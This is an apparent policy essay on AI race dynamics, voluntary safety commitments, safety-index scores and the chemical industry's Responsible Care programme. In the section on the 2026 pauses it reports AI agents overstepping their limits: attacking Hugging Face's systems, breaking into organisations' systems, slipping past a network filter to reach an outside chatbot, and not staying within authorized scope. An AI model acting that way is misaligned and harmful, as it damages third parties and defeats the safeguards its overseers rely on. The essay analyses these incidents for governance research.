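In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) divide short races into three zones by the probability of that setback. If unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, their formulas put the boundaries between zones at about 33% and 78%.

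| Probability of a setback | Best for developers together | What developers end up doing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

Only the middle zone needs governance. A penalty on all risk-taking would help there, but it would also suppress useful innovation in the low-risk zone. A regulator could confine the penalty to the middle zone only if it knew the risk and the speed of development in advance, and these are hardest to predict when a technology is new.

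Their alternative lets developers choose whether to make a binding agreement to be safe, which takes effect only if both sides join. A developer that joins and then breaks the agreement is sanctioned by its partner or an outside institution, while one that never joined can take risks without being sanctioned. Han and colleagues found that this avoided over-regulating the low-risk zone and produced more safety in the middle zone than punishment alone.

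This is the main theoretical evidence that voluntary commitments can do better than blanket regulation. But only joining is voluntary, and the sanctions for breaking the agreement are essential. SB 53's penalties for breaking a published framework work somewhat similarly, but the Joint Commitment has no equivalent penalties.

The finding also assumes that a setback hurts only the developer that took the risk. This is roughly true when a chatbot embarrasses its maker. But most victims of the disasters that SB 53 covers would be people outside the industry, so the level of risk that is best for developers as a group could be terrible for everyone else.

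### What one company can achieve alone

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify unilateral restraint. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs choose how much of their computing power to devote to making models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab would ruin all three, but each lab weighs only its own share of the danger it adds. Arriving early also improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize.

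In the main scenario, racing labs spend 50% of their computing power on capability research, finish in 18 months, and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common rule that served the labs' joint interest would extend that to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%. If only one lab slowed to that pace, its rivals would still spend 35% of their computing power on capability research, and the risk would fall to 57%. One lab's restraint achieves about 27% of the common rule's reduction in risk.

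That is a real reduction, so the model fits the claim that voluntary restraint is insufficient better than the claim that it is useless. But by the model's formula, the lab's chance of winning the prize would fall from one in three to about 1%.

Gan acknowledges that the numbers are illustrative. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. More importantly, Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. The model therefore shows what follows if competition is that strong, but is not evidence that it is. If the risk of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, the model cannot produce the assumed race, however strong the contest.

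Binding rules can limit speed or require more safety work, and the two have different effects in the model. Gan concludes that the Joint Commitment wouldn't slow the race, even if it became law, because it doesn't limit speed. But if every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%, even though the labs would put all the rest into capability research.

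*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence of how people behave under this kind of pressure. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe development was faster and brought higher immediate rewards, but it built up a private risk to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Participants who fell behind chose it more often, and risk preferences alone didn't explain the choices. The experiment didn't include boards, lawyers or conscientious engineers, so it is better evidence that falling behind tempts people to develop unsafely than of what companies do.

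### Company leaders make the argument themselves

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for companies to improve AI more slowly. He writes that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" can make the dangers of AI more acute. He says Anthropic had tried to start a "race to the top" instead, in which companies compete on safety, but he became convinced in recent months that this wasn't enough.

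He gives two reasons. AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors, and during a test in July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He worries that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

Amodei thought that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't learn much about controlling models from the weak ones of that time. He now believes that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger. He uses "pacing" to mean giving companies time to make their models safe and outside evaluators time to confirm it, rather than stopping training.

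His plan has three steps, which he says companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators:** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals.
- **Coordination among democracies:** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
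- **Global coordination:** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

The plan fits the models quite well. Evaluators address the third premise and would shorten the time a company could race in secret. They also slow development relatively little, which may be why Anthropic was willing to be the first to accept them but not the first to slow down. Amodei prefers law for controlling the pace of development. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes a later passage of the essay in which he calls regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method, since it also covers those "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

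Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that pacing is needed and promised to adopt embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the full plan. According to Fudenberg and Koh, more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need.

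The weight these statements deserve is debatable. The executives know better than anyone what pressure they are under, but "we can't slow down unless everyone does" is also convenient for a company to say while it carries on. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees completely about the race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He asks whether the industry should police itself at all.

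### Existing rewards for safety

The market may already punish careless developers. In the standard economic argument, as Askell and colleagues describe it, customers who prefer safe products will avoid unsafe ones or pay less for them, and a company that harms people may lose its reputation and face lawsuits or tougher regulation. If these losses are large enough, the only developer to move fast never gets the payoff of 4.

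*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds reputation to the race model. With some probability, the public discovers that a developer ignored safety, and nobody adopts its product. In the two-developer game, suppose a fast developer earns nothing if it is found out, and its exposure doesn't affect its rival's earnings. If the chance of discovery is above 25%, a developer with a careful rival no longer earns more by going fast, so developers who trust each other to be careful can both show restraint. Above 50%, a developer earns more by being careful whatever its rival does.

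Customers can notice that a chatbot gives bad answers, but they can't tell whether its developer properly tested whether it could help someone make biological weapons, and they may never have a reason to find out. Concern for reputation therefore probably does more to prevent common, visible failures than rare catastrophes.

Many victims of an unsafe product may not be its customers. Askell and colleagues give the example of faulty car brakes, which endanger pedestrians as well as the driver. Liability law is meant to deal with this, but a company can't pay out more than it is worth. If a company worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $1 billion. It therefore has too little reason to prevent the disaster.

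Insurers could reward safety by charging careful developers less. But they would have to estimate the risk without any record of AI catastrophes. A policy also pays only up to a limit, so the insurer has little financial interest in damage beyond it.

Askell and colleagues concluded that AI companies have the same incentives as companies in other industries, but that these incentives seem weaker for AI companies. They also warned against assuming that companies care only about profit. Many employees and executives care about harm, and treating them as if they didn't can make the assumption come true.

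### Whether rules protect incumbents

Some critics think the competition argument is itself an attempt to gain a competitive advantage. The American Conservative predicts that Amodei's proposals would create an AI cartel, because only established companies could afford to comply. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

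Legislators can limit the burden on small companies by setting thresholds. The revenue thresholds in SB 53 and the Illinois Act, for example, exempt a start-up from the heaviest duties until it is large. Thresholds work for audits and incident reports, but they work less well for limits on speed, which would have to cover any company near the frontier, including a small one about to overtake the leaders.

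The design of a speed limit also affects how much it protects incumbents. If every developer slows down equally, the leader keeps its lead, as Gan notes. In the pacing arrangement that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the leader instead waits for safety research while the follower continues at full speed until it catches up. A rule that limited how far capabilities could get ahead of safety would therefore protect incumbents much less than a uniform slowdown.

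Antitrust law raises a similar problem, because competitors who agree to release better products more slowly look a lot like a cartel. Gan suggests treating agreements on safety standards and the pace of research differently from those on prices or output, though the model doesn't show that an exemption would be harmless.

The race models can't settle this objection because neither includes market power. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, since fewer teams usually means less danger, but their model has no customers whom a monopoly could harm. Gan's model has no prices or demand.

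### Rules that go stale

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also worries that lawmaking is too slow for AI. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree. He writes that AI models have gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in about four years.

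The two-developer game shows how a penalty, like the technical details, can become outdated. A fine of 2 with a 60% chance of detection gives an expected penalty of 1.2, which is enough to deter a developer while the advantage of going fast is 1. If the market grows and that advantage doubles, the same fine is no longer enough. A penalty set as a share of revenue would keep up better with market growth.

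An outdated rule can also be too strict. In the model of Han and colleagues, a penalty that helps when the risk is moderate does harm if the technology turns out to be safer than regulators feared. An agency with the power to revise the rule could tighten or loosen it without making compliance voluntary.

### Competition between states

A national law binds only developers within its jurisdiction. If one country makes its companies slow down, companies elsewhere may overtake them, so its government faces the same choice as the careful developer in the first game. The race would then continue between countries.

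Governments openly reason this way. President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. Alberto's newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Beijing dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook".

Some researchers dispute that states are in a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) contends that advocates of racing overestimate its benefits, that haste increases several risks, and that one state's racing makes its opponents more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a leading and a lagging country, each choosing between racing and a moratorium, and suggests that both could choose the moratorium out of self-interest. The outcome depends heavily on how large an advantage the winner gets. If the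 loser of a safe race did as well as the winner, neither country would have a reason to accept extra danger to win.

Jurisdictions within a country can also compete by offering developers lighter rules. A developer can move its headquarters more easily than it can give up its customers in a large state, so a law that applies to everyone who sells there is harder to escape than one that applies only to companies based there.

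National law could also restrain the main rivals before any treaty exists, if they are in the same country. In the version of the 2013 model where teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.5 gives a safety level of 0.5, and a lead of 1 or more gives complete safety. Alberto thinks that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier and that China is too far behind for a slowdown to cost the West its lead. If he is right, an American law could restrain both companies at once, at least until China narrowed the gap.

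## What AI companies have done with their voluntary commitments

If competition weakens voluntary restraint, developers should be more likely to keep easy promises, such as publishing safety documents, than ones that could hurt their business, such as delaying a model. Companies have made public promises about frontier AI since July 2023, so there is now a record to compare with this prediction.

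### The White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that made the White House commitments, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. Each company made the same eight commitments, from which the researchers took 30 indicators word for word.

One commitment is to red-team models, which means attacking them on purpose to find their weaknesses. Another is to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because a thief who copied them could run the model without its developer's safeguards.

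| Commitment | Indicators | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every risk the commitment names |
| Sharing information on risks | 4 | All 16 companies joined a forum for this, but only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with government |
| Security of model weights | 3 | Average of 17%, with 11 companies on zero |
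| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | Average of 34.4%, with eight companies on zero |
| Watermarks and proof of origin | 4 | Average of 92.2% |
| Public reporting | 7 | All 16 reported what their models can do |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | No company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology |

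A company got a point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator describes. For example, it got the point for empowering a trust and safety team if it named such a team and showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act. The researchers used documents available by the end of 2024 and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole group settled the rest. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement. But companies got about half of the available points, so two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree about half the time. Correcting for this chance agreement would give a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.51, which is only "moderate" on the Landis and Koch scale.

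OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83.3%), and Apple lowest, with 4 (13.3%). The final version of the paper gives the average as 54% in its abstract and 53.3% in its results. The lower figure is probably right, since it equals 256 of the 480 possible points. The individual company scores add up to only 252, apparently because the paper lists Adobe at 36.7% although its group averages imply 50%.

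The paper also gives two average scores for the security of model weights, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. Here the abstract is right. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each got two of the three points, and only two other companies scored anything, so they must have got one each. That makes 8 of 48 possible points, or 17%.

A company that scored zero may still have acted. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish evidence of what they did, and a company with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it in detail. But for each of the three security points, at least one company published enough to earn it, so some disclosure is possible. The 17% is best read as the share of promised security measures for which companies published evidence.

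The scores can also be too generous. Eight companies got full marks for watermarks on audio and images without making models that produce either. Leaving out those 32 points would lower the average to 50%. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies also got credit for things they would have done anyway, such as reporting what their models can do, which every company does and which also advertises the models.

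The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69.0% on average, and the eight that signed that September scored 44.6%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, had the six highest scores. They include the companies that compete hardest to build the best model, so competition didn't stop them from documenting their safety work better than the others. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better, in which case the commitments may have changed little about what those companies did.

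### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they came with a deadline. Signatories had to publish their safety frameworks before the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. Four more companies later joined the original sixteen, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that officials last added signatories three days before the Paris summit.

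In December 2024, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* covered six signatories, of which only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks. By March 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed eleven frameworks, including new ones from Meta, Microsoft and Amazon and a draft from xAI. The deadline probably helped, but almost half of the signatories still had no framework after it passed, and METR later counted only twelve.

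The institute checked again for its July 2026 index, which covers seven signatories. Five had published frameworks, but Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai still had not, almost 16 months after the deadline. The institute lists Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as in progress. Its assessment of Anthropic's is based on the company's own account.

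Companies pledged to publish a framework and to hold back any model that stayed above their own risk thresholds. The second promise was harder to keep than the first. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a law firm's summary, lists no exception for companies whose rivals are less careful.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey, which five completed. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades from A+ to F, though not every expert graded every area. They judged companies against an absolute standard and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the grades to numbers (an A is 4, a C is 2 and an F is 0), averaged them within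 each area, and averaged the six area scores for an overall score.

| | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
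| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

"Existential safety" covers companies' plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The three leading companies got slightly better grades for their research and their support for outside researchers, but the reviewers found no explicit strategy for controlling such AI at any of them.

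The institute has published four editions, so it is possible to follow a company's overall score over time.

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
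| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |

The leading companies improved a lot in 2025 and then stopped improving. Of the eight companies in the last two editions, only Meta's score rose, and the average fell from 1.56 to 1.39. Most of that fall came from xAI and DeepSeek.

Small changes in these grades mean very little. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C by losing 0.03 points, and one passage of the July 2026 report still lists it as a C+. The institute has changed its indicators and its panel between editions. In the latest edition, it added indicators for military use and serious incidents, which may have lowered some grades. Changes in method probably don't explain OpenAI's large rise after 2024, though. OpenAI lost marks in the 2024 edition for refusing the survey, but even a whole letter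 grade in one of the six areas would account for only 0.17 of the 0.78 points it gained by July 2025.

The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2025), has campaigned for binding rules since at least 2023, so it has an interest in showing that voluntary ones fail. When the index appeared in July 2025, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said the findings "reveal that self-regulation simply isn't working". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several members of the index's panel also have significant concerns about advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes companies that publish their models' weights, because their customers can add whatever safety controls they need.

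The panel members, not the institute's staff, graded the companies. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how far the reviewers agreed. It also can't verify what companies report about themselves, and it admits that it often can't distinguish poor safety from poor disclosure.

Some of the institute's specific findings are more useful than its grades. In July 2025, it found that only Anthropic had run trials with human participants to test whether AI could help people cause biological harm. A year later, it found that no company had run such trials on the flagship models it assessed. It also reported that an OpenAI model had been in broad use inside the company for some time before outside testers finished testing it.

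### Policies that depend on competitors

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous, according to the institute's July 2026 report. Some of them cited competitors as a reason.

Anthropic made the clearest change. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pausing training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. One of the institute's reviewers thought this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

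Anthropic's reasoning has some merit, because if a careful company stops and careless ones continue, the careless ones will build the most advanced models. But at most one company can have a significant lead at any time. If every developer adopted Anthropic's condition, at most one would have to pause, and none would in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

The new policy also introduced public plans for Anthropic's safety work and public reports on the risks of its models. The reviewers praised its provisions for outsiders to review those reports. Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ in the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition to B- in July 2026. The company improved its written framework while withdrawing the promise that would have constrained it most. A single grade for the whole framework doesn't show both changes, just as Franklin's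 scores didn't separate coverage from enforcement.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has done so and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

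These conditions are much stricter than a general permission to match competitors, and OpenAI would have to announce the change, which would let outsiders criticize it. But the least careful company could still determine how far standards fall. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 8 out of 10 and a rival released a similar model with safeguards rated 2, OpenAI could drop to 3 and still be more protective. It would also decide for itself whether the extra risk was small. Several companies could each honestly judge their own extra risk to be small and together add a lot.

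Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules after its agents attacked Hugging Face, so this provision may not last.

The evidence on Google DeepMind and Meta is weaker. One reviewer judged that DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments made in earlier versions of its framework and that Meta had also retreated. The reviewers described a general pattern of policies that let developers apply their rules less strictly if competitors don't apply similar ones. This is their interpretation of the policies, and it doesn't show why either company changed its own.

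The companies' statements about a future pause follow the same pattern. In the months before the July 2026 index, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. But none of them offered to go first, and the institute notes that their proposals would take effect only if several companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify.

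When a company writes competitors into its own policy, that is fairly direct evidence that it feels competitive pressure. It is weaker evidence that competition caused the change, because blaming rivals is more comfortable than admitting that a promise was inconvenient. The law may also have contributed. SB 53 has exposed large developers to penalties for breaking their own frameworks since January 2026, less than two months before Anthropic's new version took effect. A company might reasonably prefer to remove a promise before a court can enforce it. There is no public evidence that this was Anthropic's reason, but the timing makes it hard to attribute the change to competition alone.

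### The pauses of 2026

A few months after these retreats, OpenAI and Anthropic did stop some of their work, and no regulator is known to have ordered them to.

| Company | What it stopped | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Internal work on its unreleased Astra model that didn't meet stricter controls | It couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" risk level in its framework |
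| OpenAI, August | Two weeks of training that prepares its latest models for release; its largest planned training run of this kind also waited until 28 August | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July |
| Anthropic, by the end of August | Outside tests of its models' hacking abilities, and several weeks of training in higher-risk environments | Its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests |
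| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent had got around a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot |
| OpenAI, September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests |

The companies themselves described the August pauses, OpenAI in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) and Anthropic in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). Reuters covered the restrictions on Astra and relayed a Wall Street Journal report about the shelved release. The Press Trust of India connected the September training pause to the agent that got around the filter, while the Associated Press connected it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

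These are the best examples so far of companies accepting real disadvantages without being ordered to. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra within days of Anthropic releasing Claude Opus 5.5, losing ground to a competitor at a bad time. We wouldn't expect this from the simplest version of the race argument, in which going faster is always better.

But OpenAI may have given up less than it seems. The pause lasted only two weeks. OpenAI also began releasing Astra on 3 September, after concluding that the model had reached the critical level for cybersecurity, though it withheld the most dangerous capabilities from ordinary users. A model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so OpenAI's customers might have objected to GPT-6.1 Astra even if nobody had worried about catastrophes. That makes this case closer to the second game in the previous section, where a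 developer loses by rushing.

Most of the pauses also came after something had gone wrong. The safety frameworks are supposed to make a company act earlier, when tests show that a model has become dangerous. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra are the best example, because OpenAI imposed them in response to its assessment of the model's abilities. But that assessment came less than a month after the attack on Hugging Face, so it is impossible to know whether OpenAI would have been as strict without the attack.

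### The influence of government and publicity

Both companies knew that the government could intervene. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, under an export-control directive that cited national security. The government later placed similar restrictions on a model from OpenAI. Unlike the pauses above, these measures were compulsory, but they made it much more believable that officials would stop a model if its developer didn't.

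An official at the Federal Trade Commission confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. According to Axios, the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate investigation of OpenAI over the attack in September. It isn't clear how much the companies knew about the federal inquiry when they paused, or whether it influenced them. The pause was voluntary in that no one is known to have ordered it, but a company under investigation, or expecting new laws, has an obvious reason to look careful.

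If the threat of regulation did encourage the pauses, they are poor evidence that companies would restrain themselves without it. They would instead be evidence that companies can change their behaviour because they expect a rule. Londono and others who favour self-regulation could still reply that the threat was enough and the rule unnecessary. But the threat would probably stop working if companies believed the government would never act on it.

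Publicity may also have an effect. The December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) was meant to offset competitive pressure by making companies' safety practices easy to compare. Tegmark told Axios that the index was already influencing companies' internal discussions, though he is not a neutral judge. Changes in who answers the institute's survey give his view some support. In 2024 only xAI and Zhipu AI gave substantive answers, and OpenAI declined to take part. By 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all submitted responses, but xAI had stopped.

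In July 2025 OpenAI was the only company in the index that had published its full whistleblowing policy, and the institute told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to do the same. Anthropic had published one by the next summer. SB 53, which protects employees who report certain safety concerns, took effect in between, so it is difficult to tell whether the publicity or the law prompted Anthropic to publish.

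### The missing comparison group

Researchers cannot measure how much binding requirements add because there are no similar developers without such requirements to compare against those that have them. The handful of frontier developers compete in the same markets, and the same new laws apply to most of them. Wang and colleagues concede that there is little evidence on whether voluntary or mandatory rules work better, partly because so many of the rules are new.

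Signing a public pledge doesn't reliably make a company keep it, since Mistral and Z.ai signed at Seoul and never published a framework. Companies do sometimes make sacrifices before a regulator demands them, as the shelved release shows. But neither example shows how much safer the industry would be under a particular law.

Comparing grades across countries reveals little about how AI law affects safety, because the index grades companies mostly on what they publish. A company that satisfied a regulator in private could score worse than one with a long voluntary policy. Mistral got the lowest grade despite being based in the European Union, which has some of the world's most extensive AI law, but this doesn't show that European law makes companies less safe. The institute gave a similar warning about Chinese companies in July 2025, noting that they rely less on self-governance because China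 already regulates advanced AI.

A better test is to compare different promises made by the same companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. But four of the five weakened their promises to pause, which no law was about to require. The companies, their rivals and the period were the same in both cases, so differences in company culture can't explain the result.

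However, the difference in cost might explain this pattern, since the theory of racing predicts it even without any laws. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to look at promises that cost little to keep but stayed voluntary, or expensive ones that became law.

Rewarding outsiders who report flaws, one of the White House commitments, costs a large company very little, yet half of the 16 companies scored zero on it. These companies probably don't have undisclosed reward schemes, because a scheme is useless if nobody knows about it. Low cost therefore doesn't seem to be enough to make companies keep a promise. However, many of the 16 don't build frontier models, and some may have thought the commitment hardly applied to them.

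To get better evidence from future pledges, Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after signing, explaining what they did for each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway. The answers would still be self-reported, but outsiders would have something to check.

Laws are only now starting to impose expensive duties. When Illinois starts requiring annual audits in 2028, researchers could compare developers just above the $500 million revenue threshold with those just below it. There may be only two or three companies on each side, and some may keep their revenue below the threshold or hire auditors voluntarily. The comparison would still be a more direct test of binding requirements than any evidence so far.

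## What self-regulation achieved in older industries

AI developers have a short record under voluntary commitments and an even shorter one under binding rules. Chemical makers, nuclear operators and aircraft manufacturers have decades of experience with one or both. In the chemical industry, researchers can also compare companies that joined a voluntary scheme with companies that didn't.

### Responsible Care

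In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. In 1989 the main American trade association for chemical makers responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. It had ten guiding principles and six codes, with over 100 management practices on matters such as pollution, worker safety and emergencies.

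The codes required companies to follow procedures but not to achieve specific results. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) notes that the pollution code called for ongoing reductions but let each company decide how large they should be. A company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and their chief executives signed the results. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, which would earn a 1 for sanction on the clause score, but it had never done so.

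To test whether the programme worked, King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They took emissions from a federal register to which manufacturers must report their toxic releases, and weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then calculated each facility's relative emissions:

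RE = E − E*

E is the facility's actual emissions, and E* is the predicted emissions for a facility of its size and industry. A positive figure means the facility was dirtier than its peers.

Dirtier companies were more likely to join. In the simpler of the two models, members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. Companies may have used membership as cover, or those with the most difficult pollution problems may have joined to get help, in which case they might have done even worse outside the programme.

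The second model deals with this by comparing each company with itself over time, which cancels out lasting differences between companies. The effect of membership was no longer statistically significant. This is a weak test, though, because only companies that joined or left during the period could affect the estimate, and membership grew only from 130 to 160. King and Lenox were cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, but more confident that it hadn't made members improve faster.

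The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the same period. Non-members sped up their reductions after 1990, while members continued at about their old pace. The association could still have truthfully advertised the overall drop as progress under Responsible Care.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, thought King and Lenox's figures were too unreliable to settle the question. King and Lenox had estimated the size of facilities in earlier years partly from the ratio of each year's production to the previous year's, which companies reported inconsistently. A plant whose output fell by 20% might report the ratio as 0.8, 8 or 80.

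Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a company joins Responsible Care but do not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. Suppose local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey gives Dow more reason to join. Dow's plant in Louisiana then becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated to its own pollution. If plants like the one in Louisiana become cleaner than similar plants outside the programme, the programme is probably the cause.

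The final version of the study, published in 2013, covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. On average, membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside it. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so an increase of that size would cancel more than three years of progress.

The exact figure is uncertain. An earlier version of the study found increases of 7–9% in pollution relative to plant size, and only in some versions of the model. The method also assumes that pressure on one plant doesn't affect another. If Dow had reacted to the pressure in New Jersey by moving its dirtiest production to Louisiana, the study would have wrongly attributed the increase there to Responsible Care. Still, neither pair of researchers found that members reduced pollution faster on average.

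The same two economists found a much more favourable result for accidents. Using instrumental variables again, they estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69% reduction. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimated reduction was only 0.66 per 100 plants.

A company has its own reasons to prevent an explosion, which can kill its workers and destroy its plant, but its pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Advice from other companies may be enough when a company already wants to solve the problem.

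### Outside certification

The chemical association eventually accepted that self-assessment wasn't credible. In 1992 campaigners phoned 192 Responsible Care facilities and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. From 2005 the association made members hire accredited outside auditors. Every member had to complete its first audit by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years.

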